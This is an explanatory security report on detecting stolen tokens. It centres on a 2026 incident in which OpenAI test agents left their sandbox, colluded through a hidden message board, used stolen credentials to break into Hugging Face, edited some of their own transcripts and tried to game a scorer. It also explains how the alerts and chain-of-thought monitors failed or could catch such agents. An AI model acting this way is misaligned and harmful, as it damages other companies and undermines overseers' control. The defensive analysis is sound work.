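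If the logs don't record when data is read, the company has to assume after an infostealer infection that the thief read the employee's stored AI conversations. It should end the employee's AI sessions, replace the API keys on that machine, and then search the conversations for other passwords and keys to replace. The company can limit the loss beforehand by separating its credentials. The key stolen from METR gave access only to public models, because METR kept the keys for unreleased models and hidden reasoning separate and the researcher had no access to those keys.

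## Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used other people's tokens to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were looking for a way to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each built around a flawed program, and some of them appear to be impossible. The agents got out of the closed test environment through a shared internal service, collected credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

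By 13 July, Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but did not know whose it was. OpenAI had by then received two alerts about its agents' behaviour but did not know that the agents had reached another company.

### Where the 17,613 actions came from

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. A detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The replay page that goes with it, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company:

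| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

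The record of these actions comes from the agents' own logs rather than Hugging Face's ordinary ones. The agents worked from a test application that they had taken over after a customer of Modal, a cloud company, left it open to the internet. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this outside machine while it was stopping the intrusion. According to the company's description, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it then turned the entries into shell commands and test submissions and matched them with its own logs from the servers that process datasets, its programming interface, and the container the agents had broken into.

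An action that appears in both kinds of log reached Hugging Face, while one that appears only in the agents' log may have failed on the way or gone to another company. The support company compared its logs in the same way, but here the victim had obtained the intruder's log, which few victims can expect to do.

The total includes only the activity Hugging Face could recover, so the agents did more than this. It also includes two days of activity outside Hugging Face. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, puts the agents' time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days.

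The companies' records also differ on some times. According to noze's summary, the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal application from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report puts the first code execution there at 08:30. Hugging Face's version is probably more accurate because it is based on logs from the machine itself, and OpenAI may have missed an earlier run among the tens of thousands it had to search.

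### One agent or seven hundred

Hugging Face's account refers throughout to "the agent". From its side, the activity looked like one campaign that used many short-lived machines, but OpenAI's records show many separate agents. OpenAI gave two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's package service, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

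The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the datasets the agents opened that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Stated reasoning doesn't prove a motive, as an earlier section explained, but hundreds of agents discussing the scorer with one another are better evidence than a list of opened files.

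The three investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, their data left out a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of model credits.

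Some evidence lay outside both companies, because the agents passed data and commands through public services, as well as through datasets on Hugging Face's own site. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. Investigators should copy such files early, because whoever controls the account can delete them.

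### An alert that woke nobody

Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion while it was happening. The company uses a language model to sort the many signals these tools produce, and says that correlating several signals exposed the compromise. Staff still responded late, and summaries of the company's timeline differ on why. According to noze, the signals were not correlated during the attack. Hatagale writes that the tools did combine the signals, but that the resulting alert was never rated severe enough to page the on-call team. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives the same explanation as Hatagale.

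The evidence favours Hatagale's version. Hugging Face's disclosure says the correlation worked, and the repairs it lists include paging somebody within minutes of a high-severity signal, on any day of the week. Even noze reports that the alerts' severity stayed too low. The distinction matters to other companies because missing correlation calls for shared identifiers and joined logs, while wrong severity calls for a different rule about when to page someone.

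Paging someone promptly would have helped a great deal. The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI calculates that the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code in one container to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers managed together). The defender in the Sysdig case had less than six minutes. At Hugging Face, somebody who woke up three hours after the first command would still have had almost ten hours before the agents gained that access.

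Severity is hard to set when each signal is weak. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the agents' early exploration consisted of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. One remedy is to add up the scores for each account or machine over time. Suppose a probe scores 5 points and the system pages staff at 50. A single probe would not page anyone, but twelve probes by one account within an hour would total 60 points and trigger a page.

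The many failed actions made the important ones harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56 that copied data out, about 0.3%. A rule that scores each action separately has to find those 56 among thousands of failed attempts. The failures also help detection, because a burst of refused requests from a server that normally processes datasets is itself a warning sign.

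Elastic lists several traits that Hugging Face's responders thought typical of agents rather than people. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed a skilful step with a malformed command, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches contained the names of test tasks, which revealed what they were looking for. Elastic advises using these traits to help sort alerts, but not to trigger alerts on their own. A company's legitimate agents also repeat themselves and make odd mistakes.

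### A scan that missed three quarters of the secrets

Once the intruder was out, Hugging Face needed a list of every credential the agents had touched, because each one would keep working until someone replaced it. According to noze's summary, searching the logs for strings that look like tokens found only 25% of the secrets. The agents had compressed much of the stolen data, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces before storing it, so the logs held those tokens in a form the search could not recognize.

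The agents had left the key to the scrambled data in their own logs. Once Hugging Face worked out the scrambling scheme and applied the key, it recovered about four times as many secrets as the plain scan had found. If the new total had been 400, for example, the plain scan would have found 100, and the company might have replaced only those and left the other 300 working. The new total may still be incomplete, because Hugging Face could not read all of the scrambled data, though it could read most of it.

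Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first used externally hosted models, which Hatagale and noze identify as Claude Opus and Fable. This attempt failed because the work required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of these requests. A request to explain a malicious script could come from someone investigating an attack or someone preparing one, and a model cannot reliably distinguish the two.

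Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and used Nvidia's compressed version on its own servers. This also kept the log's many working credentials inside the company. Pasting such a log into a hosted service adds another place from which credentials can leak, which is a real risk because prompts were stolen from model hosts in 2026.

If providers loosened their safeguards for people who say they are defenders, an attacker could make the same claim and paste in the same log. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could approve known security teams in advance, but an approval that arrives days after an intrusion is little help. SANS argues that a process for requesting exceptions does not replace a fallback model that the company has already tested. A company can run that test with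 logs from an old incident and check whether the model answers, how fast it is, and whether it finds the credentials that the investigators found at the time. Small companies may not own the hardware for a large model and would have to arrange access beforehand.

An analyst model that doesn't refuse a request can still make mistakes. SANS describes the evidence as polluted with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malware for hiding an intruder. A model may report that code as a real infection, and it may also make the kind of unsupported claims that Yun and colleagues measured. The results of the key search were easier to trust because an ordinary program can check them, and the issuer can confirm whether a recovered string is a valid token.

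Other conclusions did not depend on a model. Hugging Face used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, and it compared its published software packages with their expected fingerprints and found no changes. The only customer content it found the agents had opened was five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. OpenAI also lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded.

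### Tokens from the wrong place

The agents used many kinds of stolen credential, and several appeared far from where they belonged. This table combines OpenAI's account with noze's. The last column is inferred from the methods in earlier sections.

| Credential | Where it belonged | Where the agents used it | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 users' Hugging Face tokens | The users' own programs | OpenAI's test environment and outside relays | One source testing many people's tokens |
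| Token for the company's messaging service | A Hugging Face program | Several chains of relays | An unfamiliar and changing address |
| Forged token for internal storage | Hugging Face's own services | The application at Modal | An outside address, and no record that the issuer created it |
| VPN key | Automated jobs that build and test software | The application at Modal | A new device joining from outside |

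On 10 July, an agent found the users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, checked that they worked, and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Users may use their tokens from anywhere, so a request from an unfamiliar address is only weak evidence of theft. But Hugging Face had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset, so it could have searched public datasets for its own token format, as Cloudflare did with its support tickets, and cancelled the tokens before anyone used them.

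The forged token resembles those used in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. The agents had found a signing key among Hugging Face's stored secrets, so they could produce valid tokens. On 12 July they used one from the Modal application to download a 731-megabyte file from a user's private storage. Cancelling individual tokens would not have stopped the agents, who could make another in seconds, so Hugging Face had to replace the key.

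The VPN key weakened checks on a request's origin more, because a company's VPN puts a distant machine on its internal network. Hugging Face restricted access to its code repositories by network, so a stolen token for the code would not have worked without an internal connection. The agents extracted the VPN key at 20:18 on 11 July. At 22:59 the next day, they used it to enrol the Modal application in Hugging Face's network, and less than two hours later they were downloading source code through that connection.

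The code server received those requests from an address inside the company's network, so a list of permitted addresses like the one that protected Okta would have let them through. Their outside origin was visible only one step earlier, when a machine in another company's cloud joined the network. The VPN service's log is therefore the one to watch. An alert for any new device that joins from an unfamiliar network, or for an automation key used by something other than an automation server, would have left nearly two hours to prevent the download.

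It is unclear how often the agents did this. Hatagale says they enrolled 181 times, but noze says they could reach 181 devices that had already joined. The VPN service would have recorded 181 enrollments, and they would be one of the clearest warning signs in the case, whereas 181 reachable devices would only show the size of the network. Hatagale adds that the agents ran the VPN program with its logging turned off, which is another reason to rely on the service's log rather than the machine's.

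Neither published account connects any of Hugging Face's signals with the origin of a token, such as a login from an unexpected location. The accounts mention signals from monitoring running programs and from the company's central security log, so the alarms probably concerned what programs were doing on the servers.

Elastic has matched its own detection rules to the published attack behaviour. One rule raises an alert when someone uses a server's cloud credentials to call GetCallerIdentity, often a thief's first request, from a network whose owner has not been seen before. Elastic replayed the attack with invented data, which shows how its product would combine the alerts but not whether the rules would have raised them at Hugging Face.

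SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use. This advice is old and would have covered most of the entries in the table. But short lifetimes alone would not have stopped the agents, because they worked fast and could often fetch or forge a new token.

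### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others getting internet access they were not supposed to have. The board was in Artifactory, the program that supplied the agents with software packages. Three alerts followed:

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they did |
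|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A program was probing many network ports | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under heavy use | Unauthorised accounts and plug-ins, and administrator-level control by agents | Took it offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Artifactory's cloud roles were making unusual identity-related requests | Agents with growing control over OpenAI's research servers | Stopped ExploitGym and began a wider investigation |

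On 27 June the tool detected the probing, within about a day of the agents' break-in to Artifactory. The responders traced it to the right test and identified the message board, but they failed to make the right decision about what they had found. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look as though it is doing its job, and the people on call had no rule for when such behaviour had gone too far. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

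OpenAI learned of the compromise on 5 July, when the agents overloaded the internal package service and the outage triggered an alert. The agents had created their first administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, almost nine days earlier. New administrator accounts on such a service should be rare, so an alert for each one would have taken little effort and seldom gone off. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

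The response this time was much stronger. Staff preserved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding it, which is probably why OpenAI can now date the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise what the message board meant, although the 27 June responders had already described it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

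OpenAI's report describes no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the entire intrusion at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) gives the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03 and concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own servers, not Hugging Face's. At 14:43, the agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, some of which belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48, they created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The delay made the alert much less useful, and OpenAI has since started building a tool that can halt a whole class of tests at once.

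### One credential for many workloads

Until the rebuild, OpenAI deliberately had many of its research workloads sign in to Artifactory with the same credential, because they all needed the same permission to fetch packages. Artifactory's log therefore recorded the same identity for all of them, and that identity could narrow a request to the group but not to a single workload.

OpenAI does not say how much this slowed its investigators, but tracing a request to an agent through such logs takes several steps. Someone has to take the sender's address and the time, look up which container had that address at that moment, and then find the transcript of the agent running in it. Containers that last minutes reuse addresses, and each lookup needs its own log, so the trace fails if one log is missing. If each workload had had its own credential, the first log entry would have identified the agent.

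The transcripts made up for some of this. The harness recorded what each agent did, so OpenAI can say, for example, that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a token from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A company that keeps only the service's log could not have told the two models' actions apart.

After 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. According to Willison, the agents then found a way to leave messages without signing in. This made attribution harder, because a request without a credential carries no identity to log.

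When an agent posted a Hugging Face token on the message board, any of several hundred other agents could use it. In Hugging Face's log, all their requests would appear under one account, just as all of a relay's buyers appear under one stolen key.

Hugging Face also had a much more powerful shared credential of its own. Its internal access tool used the same credential on several clusters, and a configuration error had given that credential full administrator rights. According to Hatagale, the agents gained control of two clusters within one second of each other. A defender can tell from a log entry under such a credential that the access tool was used, but not who used it, and cannot cancel the credential for one cluster without cutting off the rest.

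### The credentials that both companies had found

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to an account at another online service, where the agents had stored files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the investigators contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. In its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

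Each of these facts alone could have had another explanation. Exposed credentials circulate, so two thieves can easily hold the same one. The network name was harder to explain otherwise, since it pointed to a particular internal service at OpenAI. Together, the facts led OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it said so publicly on 21 July. A week had passed since the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

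The link depended on both companies having a record of which credentials were involved. If Hugging Face had cancelled all the credentials without listing them, it could not have recognised the two that OpenAI found. The list can hold hashes instead of working tokens, so two companies can compare entries by email without exposing the tokens. Hugging Face could have published the hashes with its announcement so that any company that found the agents' files could check for a match.

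The agents also tried to alter their own records. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Would a page have come a day earlier?

OpenAI has since extended monitoring that it previously used mainly on its internal coding agents. A second model reads an agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, and looks for signs of misbehavior such as cheating or getting around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and if staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

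OpenAI claims that this system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Its own list of events makes the timing plausible:

```
First internet access after the rebuild:     8 July, 00:06
First message on the new board:              8 July, 16:01
Latest time for a page a full day early:    10 July, 04:38
First data from a Hugging Face server:      11 July, 04:38
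```

If the monitor had detected nothing before the first message on the board, it could still have waited more than 36 hours to send the page and been a day early. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI describes their reasoning about deceiving the scorer as highly explicit, and Wijk and colleagues quote an agent expressing excitement at discovering the board. A monitor that reads such text has much more evidence than one that watches for network probes.

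But the claim is about an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew. The company says it has improved its ability to find this sort of behaviour with hindsight, and a detector adjusted after studying an attack will naturally do well on that attack. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its statements was outside their task.

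OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to attack software. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of 30,000 runs, staff would receive 150 false alerts, which would take 75 hours to check at half an hour each. The claim that the system would have paged someone would still be correct, even though staff might have to check many false alerts before reaching the true one.

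The history of the three alerts also casts doubt on how much an earlier page would have helped. On 27 June, responders received an alert, understood its cause, and let the run continue. An earlier page would have helped only if responders had decided differently. The new rule that work stops unless staff can rule out a problem is therefore at least as important as the monitor, because it removes the choice that responders got wrong in June. OpenAI would make a stronger case by publishing how often the monitor pages staff during ordinary tests and how often staff then stop the work.

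The method may also become less useful with newer models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less effective. If later agents write less about their intentions, the monitor will have to rely more on their tool calls. The records from this incident suggest which calls to look for, since the agents had to create accounts, test tokens and join networks regardless of what they wrote.

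## Key-bound tokens and decoy tokens

Detecting stolen tokens by address involves guessing who holds a token. Key-bound tokens and decoy tokens remove the need to guess. A key-bound token works only with a private key that its owner keeps, so a thief's attempt to use a copied token fails and leaves a record. A decoy token looks real but has no legitimate user, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

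### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Issuers already sign tokens with a private key, and services check the signature with the matching public key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an addition to OAuth published in 2023 as the internet standard RFC 9449, requires the client to have a key pair too, and ties the token to it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe these steps:

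1. The client creates a key pair and asks the issuer for a token. It attaches a proof, which is a short signed text that includes the public key.
2. The issuer checks the signature and writes the public key's fingerprint into the token.
3. For every request to a service, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token. This proof contains a unique identifier, the web method (such as GET or POST), the address of the service, the time and a hash of the token.
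4. The service checks each of these, and compares the public key in the proof with the fingerprint in the token. It grants access only if everything matches.

The private key never leaves the client, so a token that leaks through a server log or a support ticket is useless on its own.

### One request and one replay

Suppose the customer database from the support example adopts DPoP, and the issuer ties token D-7 to the harness's key, which has the fingerprint 7Qm2. To change the address of customer 1093, the harness sends the token with this proof (the values are invented and shortened):

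```
{"typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": <harness's public key>}
{"jti": "p-3305",                       unique identifier
 "htm": "POST",                         method
 "htu": "https://db.example.com/mcp",   address of the service
 "iat": 1789380139,                     time, here 10:02:19
 "ath": "c40e91"}                       hash of token D-7
<signature made with the harness's private key>
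```

At 10:41:50, a stranger with a copy of D-7 tries to export the customer table. He doesn't have the harness's private key, so he signs a proof with his own.

| The database checks | Harness, 10:02:19 | Stranger, 10:41:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature against the public key in the proof | Valid | Valid |
| Method and address | Match | Match |
| Time | Current | Current |
| Unique identifier | New | New |
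| Hash of the token | Matches | Matches |
| Fingerprint of the public key against the token | 7Qm2, matches | b81x, does not match |
| Result | Address changed | Refused |

If the stranger had put the harness's public key in his proof, the signature check would have failed instead. A proof captured at 10:02 would have been almost 40 minutes old, and services should accept proofs for only seconds or minutes. He could also have sent D-7 as a bearer token with no proof, but a service that supports DPoP must refuse that. A service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept it, so the protection depends on every service that takes the token supporting DPoP.

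For a key that doesn't match, Fett and colleagues give an example reply with the code 401 and the description "Invalid DPoP key binding". They don't define a log entry, so the database's developers have to decide what to keep. A useful entry would be:

```
{"time":          "2026-09-14T10:41:50Z",
 "operation":     "export_customers",
 "token_id":      "D-7",
 "status":        401,
 "reason":        "Invalid DPoP key binding",
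 "expected_key":  "7Qm2",
 "presented_key": "b81x",
 "proof":         "q-0017",
 "address":       "203.0.113.77"}
```

This is strong evidence that somebody else holds a copy of D-7, and an analyst can see it without a list of expected addresses. The analyst must first rule out an innocent explanation, since a harness that restarts, creates a new key pair and then loads its old token from disk would cause the same refusal. The two fingerprints help distinguish these cases, because a restarted harness would soon obtain a new token and make successful requests with its new key, while b81x would never appear in a successful request if it belonged to a thief. If b81x turned up with five other tokens, one thief probably has them all, even if the requests come from different addresses. A log that kept only the code 401 would lose this evidence, since expired tokens produce the same code.

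The harness creates the proof's identifier and the database receives it, so an investigator can match their log entries exactly if both record it. A request in the database's log that has a valid proof but no matching entry in the harness's log would suggest that somebody had used the key outside the harness's recorded tool calls.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A DPoP proof covers the method and URL of a request but not its body. If a service gives each operation its own URL, this largely ties the proof to one operation. MCP, however, sends every tool call as a POST request, usually to a single URL, so the proofs for get_customer and export_customers differ only in their identifiers and times. An attacker who intercepted a token with a fresh proof could attach both to a different call.

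Encryption normally prevents the interception, and a service can also refuse any identifier it has already seen. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this check isn't always feasible, for example when several servers behind one address don't share memory. They allow extra fields in the proof, so an MCP service could also require a hash of the request body.

A thief might also prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable value, called a nonce, that the client must include in its next proofs. Without a nonce, the token hash in each proof still limits prepared proofs to that token's lifetime, which is a good reason to keep the lifetime short.

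No such remedy exists for an intruder who can run code where the client runs. If a security chip holds the private key, the intruder can't copy the key but can have the chip sign proofs for as long as the client is online, then send the signed requests from anywhere. A hidden instruction can also cause harm without an intruder, because if the agent obeys it, the harness signs the harmful call like any other.

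Many harnesses run in containers and may keep the private key in a file next to the token. A thief who copies the folder then has both. DPoP would have made the tokens that customers pasted into Cloudflare's support tickets useless to the thieves. It might not have protected the Drift tokens, because those intruders were inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have taken the keys too.

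### Certificates, browser sessions and Windows devices

Certificate-bound tokens apply the same principle to the encrypted connection. A certificate is a file that contains a public key and the name of its owner. The client presents it when opening the connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token. Because the proof covers the connection, it protects the whole message, and the client doesn't have to sign each request. But the company has to issue and renew a certificate for every client, and a load balancer that ends the encrypted connection has to forward the certificate details to the service behind it. Certificates work poorly in browsers, which is one reason Fett and colleagues give for DPoP, but they suit an agent that runs on a company's own servers.

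An agent that operates a browser relies on session cookies, which the OAuth designs don't cover. Google Chrome can protect these cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials. When somebody signs in to a participating website, Chrome creates a key pair on the device. On a Windows computer, the private key stays in the security chip, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. The website can issue short-lived cookies and renew them only if Chrome proves that it still has the key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

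Rubery says the feature first appeared in Chrome 145, while Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that it was released publicly in version 146 in April and that macOS support will come in a later release. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that it has been on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows since 28 May. None of these announcements covers Linux, which many browser agents run on.

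Microsoft's Token Protection ties refresh tokens to a device. When a user registers a computer running Windows 10 or later, Microsoft binds the user's main sign-in token to a secret on that computer. A company can then set a policy that requires programs to use a bound token when they request access to a resource. Microsoft built Token Protection before DPoP became a standard and uses its own format. The policy doesn't bind the access tokens that programs obtain afterwards, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires.

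| Design | What it protects | Availability in late 2026 | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Access tokens and some refresh tokens | Finished standard, but each issuer and service has to add it | MCP's own DPoP specification is unfinished |
| Certificate-bound tokens | Access tokens | Finished standard | Every agent needs a certificate |
| Device-bound browser sessions | Cookies | Chrome on Windows, for websites that support it | Browsers on Linux servers |
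| Microsoft Token Protection | Refresh tokens | Native programs on registered Windows devices | Web clients and agents on servers |

### Replaying Microsoft's tokens in a laboratory

Outsiders can test how well Microsoft's controls stop a copied token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, published in August 2026 by the German security company ERNW, describes experiments on the service that issues Microsoft's tokens.

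Without Token Protection, the testers could use a copied refresh token as often as they liked. Microsoft sends a new refresh token with every renewal but leaves the old one valid, so the owner and the thief can both keep renewing and neither sees an error. Salesforce's rotation would have exposed the second user, but a defender with Microsoft accounts has to find the thief in the sign-in log.

The testers could still partly get around Token Protection in the default setup that Microsoft recommends. The policy applies only to certain kinds of device, which Microsoft identifies partly by the client's name, and the sender can choose that name. A request with a different name or from a web client could therefore fall outside the policy. A company can narrow this gap by refusing sign-ins from kinds of device that its staff don't use and by putting web clients under a separate rule, such as a list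 of permitted networks. A sign-in from a different operating system than the user's usual one should also trigger an alert.

The testers also found that a thief can use one program's refresh token to obtain access tokens for another, with permissions that the user never gave the first. This is possible because Microsoft lets a family of its own programs share refresh tokens. Researchers from the security company Secureworks reported this to Microsoft in 2021. Microsoft replied that the sharing was deliberate, so that people sign in only once, and that the token never grants more access than the user already has. That is true, but it doesn't help a user who approved only one program with narrow permissions. The log may list the thief's requests under a different program from the one whose token was stolen, so an investigator should search by session identifier.

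ERNW also measured what happens when the company cuts the thief off. Microsoft's near-immediate revocation, called Continuous Access Evaluation, worked with only 33 of 740 Microsoft services (4.5%). Another 40 services encrypted their tokens, so the testers couldn't check them. Elsewhere, a stolen access token may go on working until it expires, though some events, such as deleting the user's account, can end it sooner. Among the four services that Microsoft officially lists, the delay varied:

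| Service | Time until a revoked token stopped working |
|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams | About 10 to 30 seconds |
| Microsoft Graph | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Exchange (mail) | Usually about 5 minutes |

These times are approximate because the testers took three measurements for each kind of event and checked only every ten seconds. Five minutes is still a long time when an agent does the stealing, as the Sysdig case showed.

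### What the agent protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require key-bound tokens. The July 2026 version makes authorization optional, and DPoP doesn't appear in its rules for servers that use authorization. Those rules also require the word "Bearer" before the token, but a DPoP token is sent with the word "DPoP" instead. A company that wants key-bound tokens on its MCP servers therefore needs an extension that both client and server support.

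This version of Model Context Protocol does include some weaker protection. A server must refuse any token that the issuer did not create for it, so a token stolen from one server shouldn't work at another, though it still works at the first. The protocol also requires issuers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as one on a user's laptop. In ERNW's tests, Microsoft's issuer did not rotate these tokens, so a company that uses it for such clients shouldn't rely on rotation to reveal a thief.

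This may change in 2027. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a finished DPoP specification among its priorities and sets the next release for 30 March 2027; the earlier target was December 2026. The roadmap is explicitly not a commitment. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on API keys pasted into a settings file and on long-lived refresh tokens.

A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other work, lets each service choose its authentication method. According to *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial guide at ai-era.pages.dev, version 1.0 requires a server to authenticate every request but accepts API keys, OAuth tokens and client certificates. An agent can therefore comply with a plain API key that anyone could copy.

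Many services, including most of the model providers whose keys end up in relays, accept only ordinary API keys. A company can put such a key in a proxy, as Anthropic does with its vault, and require the agent to use a key-bound token to reach the proxy. A copy of the agent's token is then useless, but the API key in the proxy is still as easy to copy as before.

Key-bound tokens make delegation harder. Suppose the support agent starts a sub-agent to check whether 14 Mill Lane exists. If the agent passes on only D-7, the sub-agent can't sign proofs, so the database refuses its requests. If the agent also passes on the private key, the two programs share one identity, and the log no longer shows which of them did what. The sub-agent should instead create its own key pair and get a new token from the issuer, with permission to look up addresses but not change them. The log should contain both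 tokens' identifiers and the link between them.

A task with forty sub-agents needs forty such exchanges, and MCP has no standard way to do them yet. According to its roadmap announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's authorization is designed for a person who approves access in a browser, but more and more callers are agents whose user isn't present. The project plans to define how these agents prove their own identity and pass narrower authority to sub-agents.

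### Where to put a decoy token

A company can plant decoy tokens, often called canary tokens, without waiting for any protocol. A typical decoy is a real AWS key for an account with no permissions, so a thief can't use it to gain access. AWS refuses anyone who tries the key but records the attempt, and an alarm on that key notifies the security team.

A decoy should go somewhere a thief would search but ordinary work never touches, such as an old settings file on a build server, a forgotten entry in a store of secrets or a closed support ticket. Each copy should have a different value, and the company should keep a list of where it put each one. If the decoy from ticket 3120 raises an alarm, somebody has read the old tickets, and the company knows which other secrets to replace. The company should keep the list where neither agents nor most staff can read it.

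One decoy among many real keys may not be enough. If a thief picks 10 of 50 keys at random and one of the 50 is a decoy, he has a 20% chance of hitting it. With five decoys among the 50, the chance rises to about 69%:

```
1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) = 0.69
```

Thieves often test everything they take, as the people behind the Gainsight theft and React2Keys did, and a single decoy is enough to detect them. But a thief who goes straight for one particular database, or who only reads documents, won't use the decoy.

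Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected an intrusion with a decoy token in April 2025. An attacker exploited a faulty automated workflow in one of the company's public code projects and copied the secrets that the workflow could read, including the decoy. The decoy's use alerted the security team, which shut off the workflows and replaced the exposed credentials. Grafana reported no access to its production systems or customer data.

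### Why decoys raise few false alarms

A detector that examines every session makes mistakes in proportion to the traffic, as the earlier calculation for a hypothetical company showed. A decoy doesn't examine legitimate sessions, so its false alarms come only from people and programs that find it and try it, such as a new employee, a security scanner or an agent exploring the system.

If that happened twice every 100 days, which is the company's average time between thefts, and the decoys caught half of all thefts, the company would average four false alarms for each real one. One alarm in five would be genuine, compared with one in 2,001 for the detector. The two methods work well together because the detector can catch a thief who uses real tokens but no decoys.

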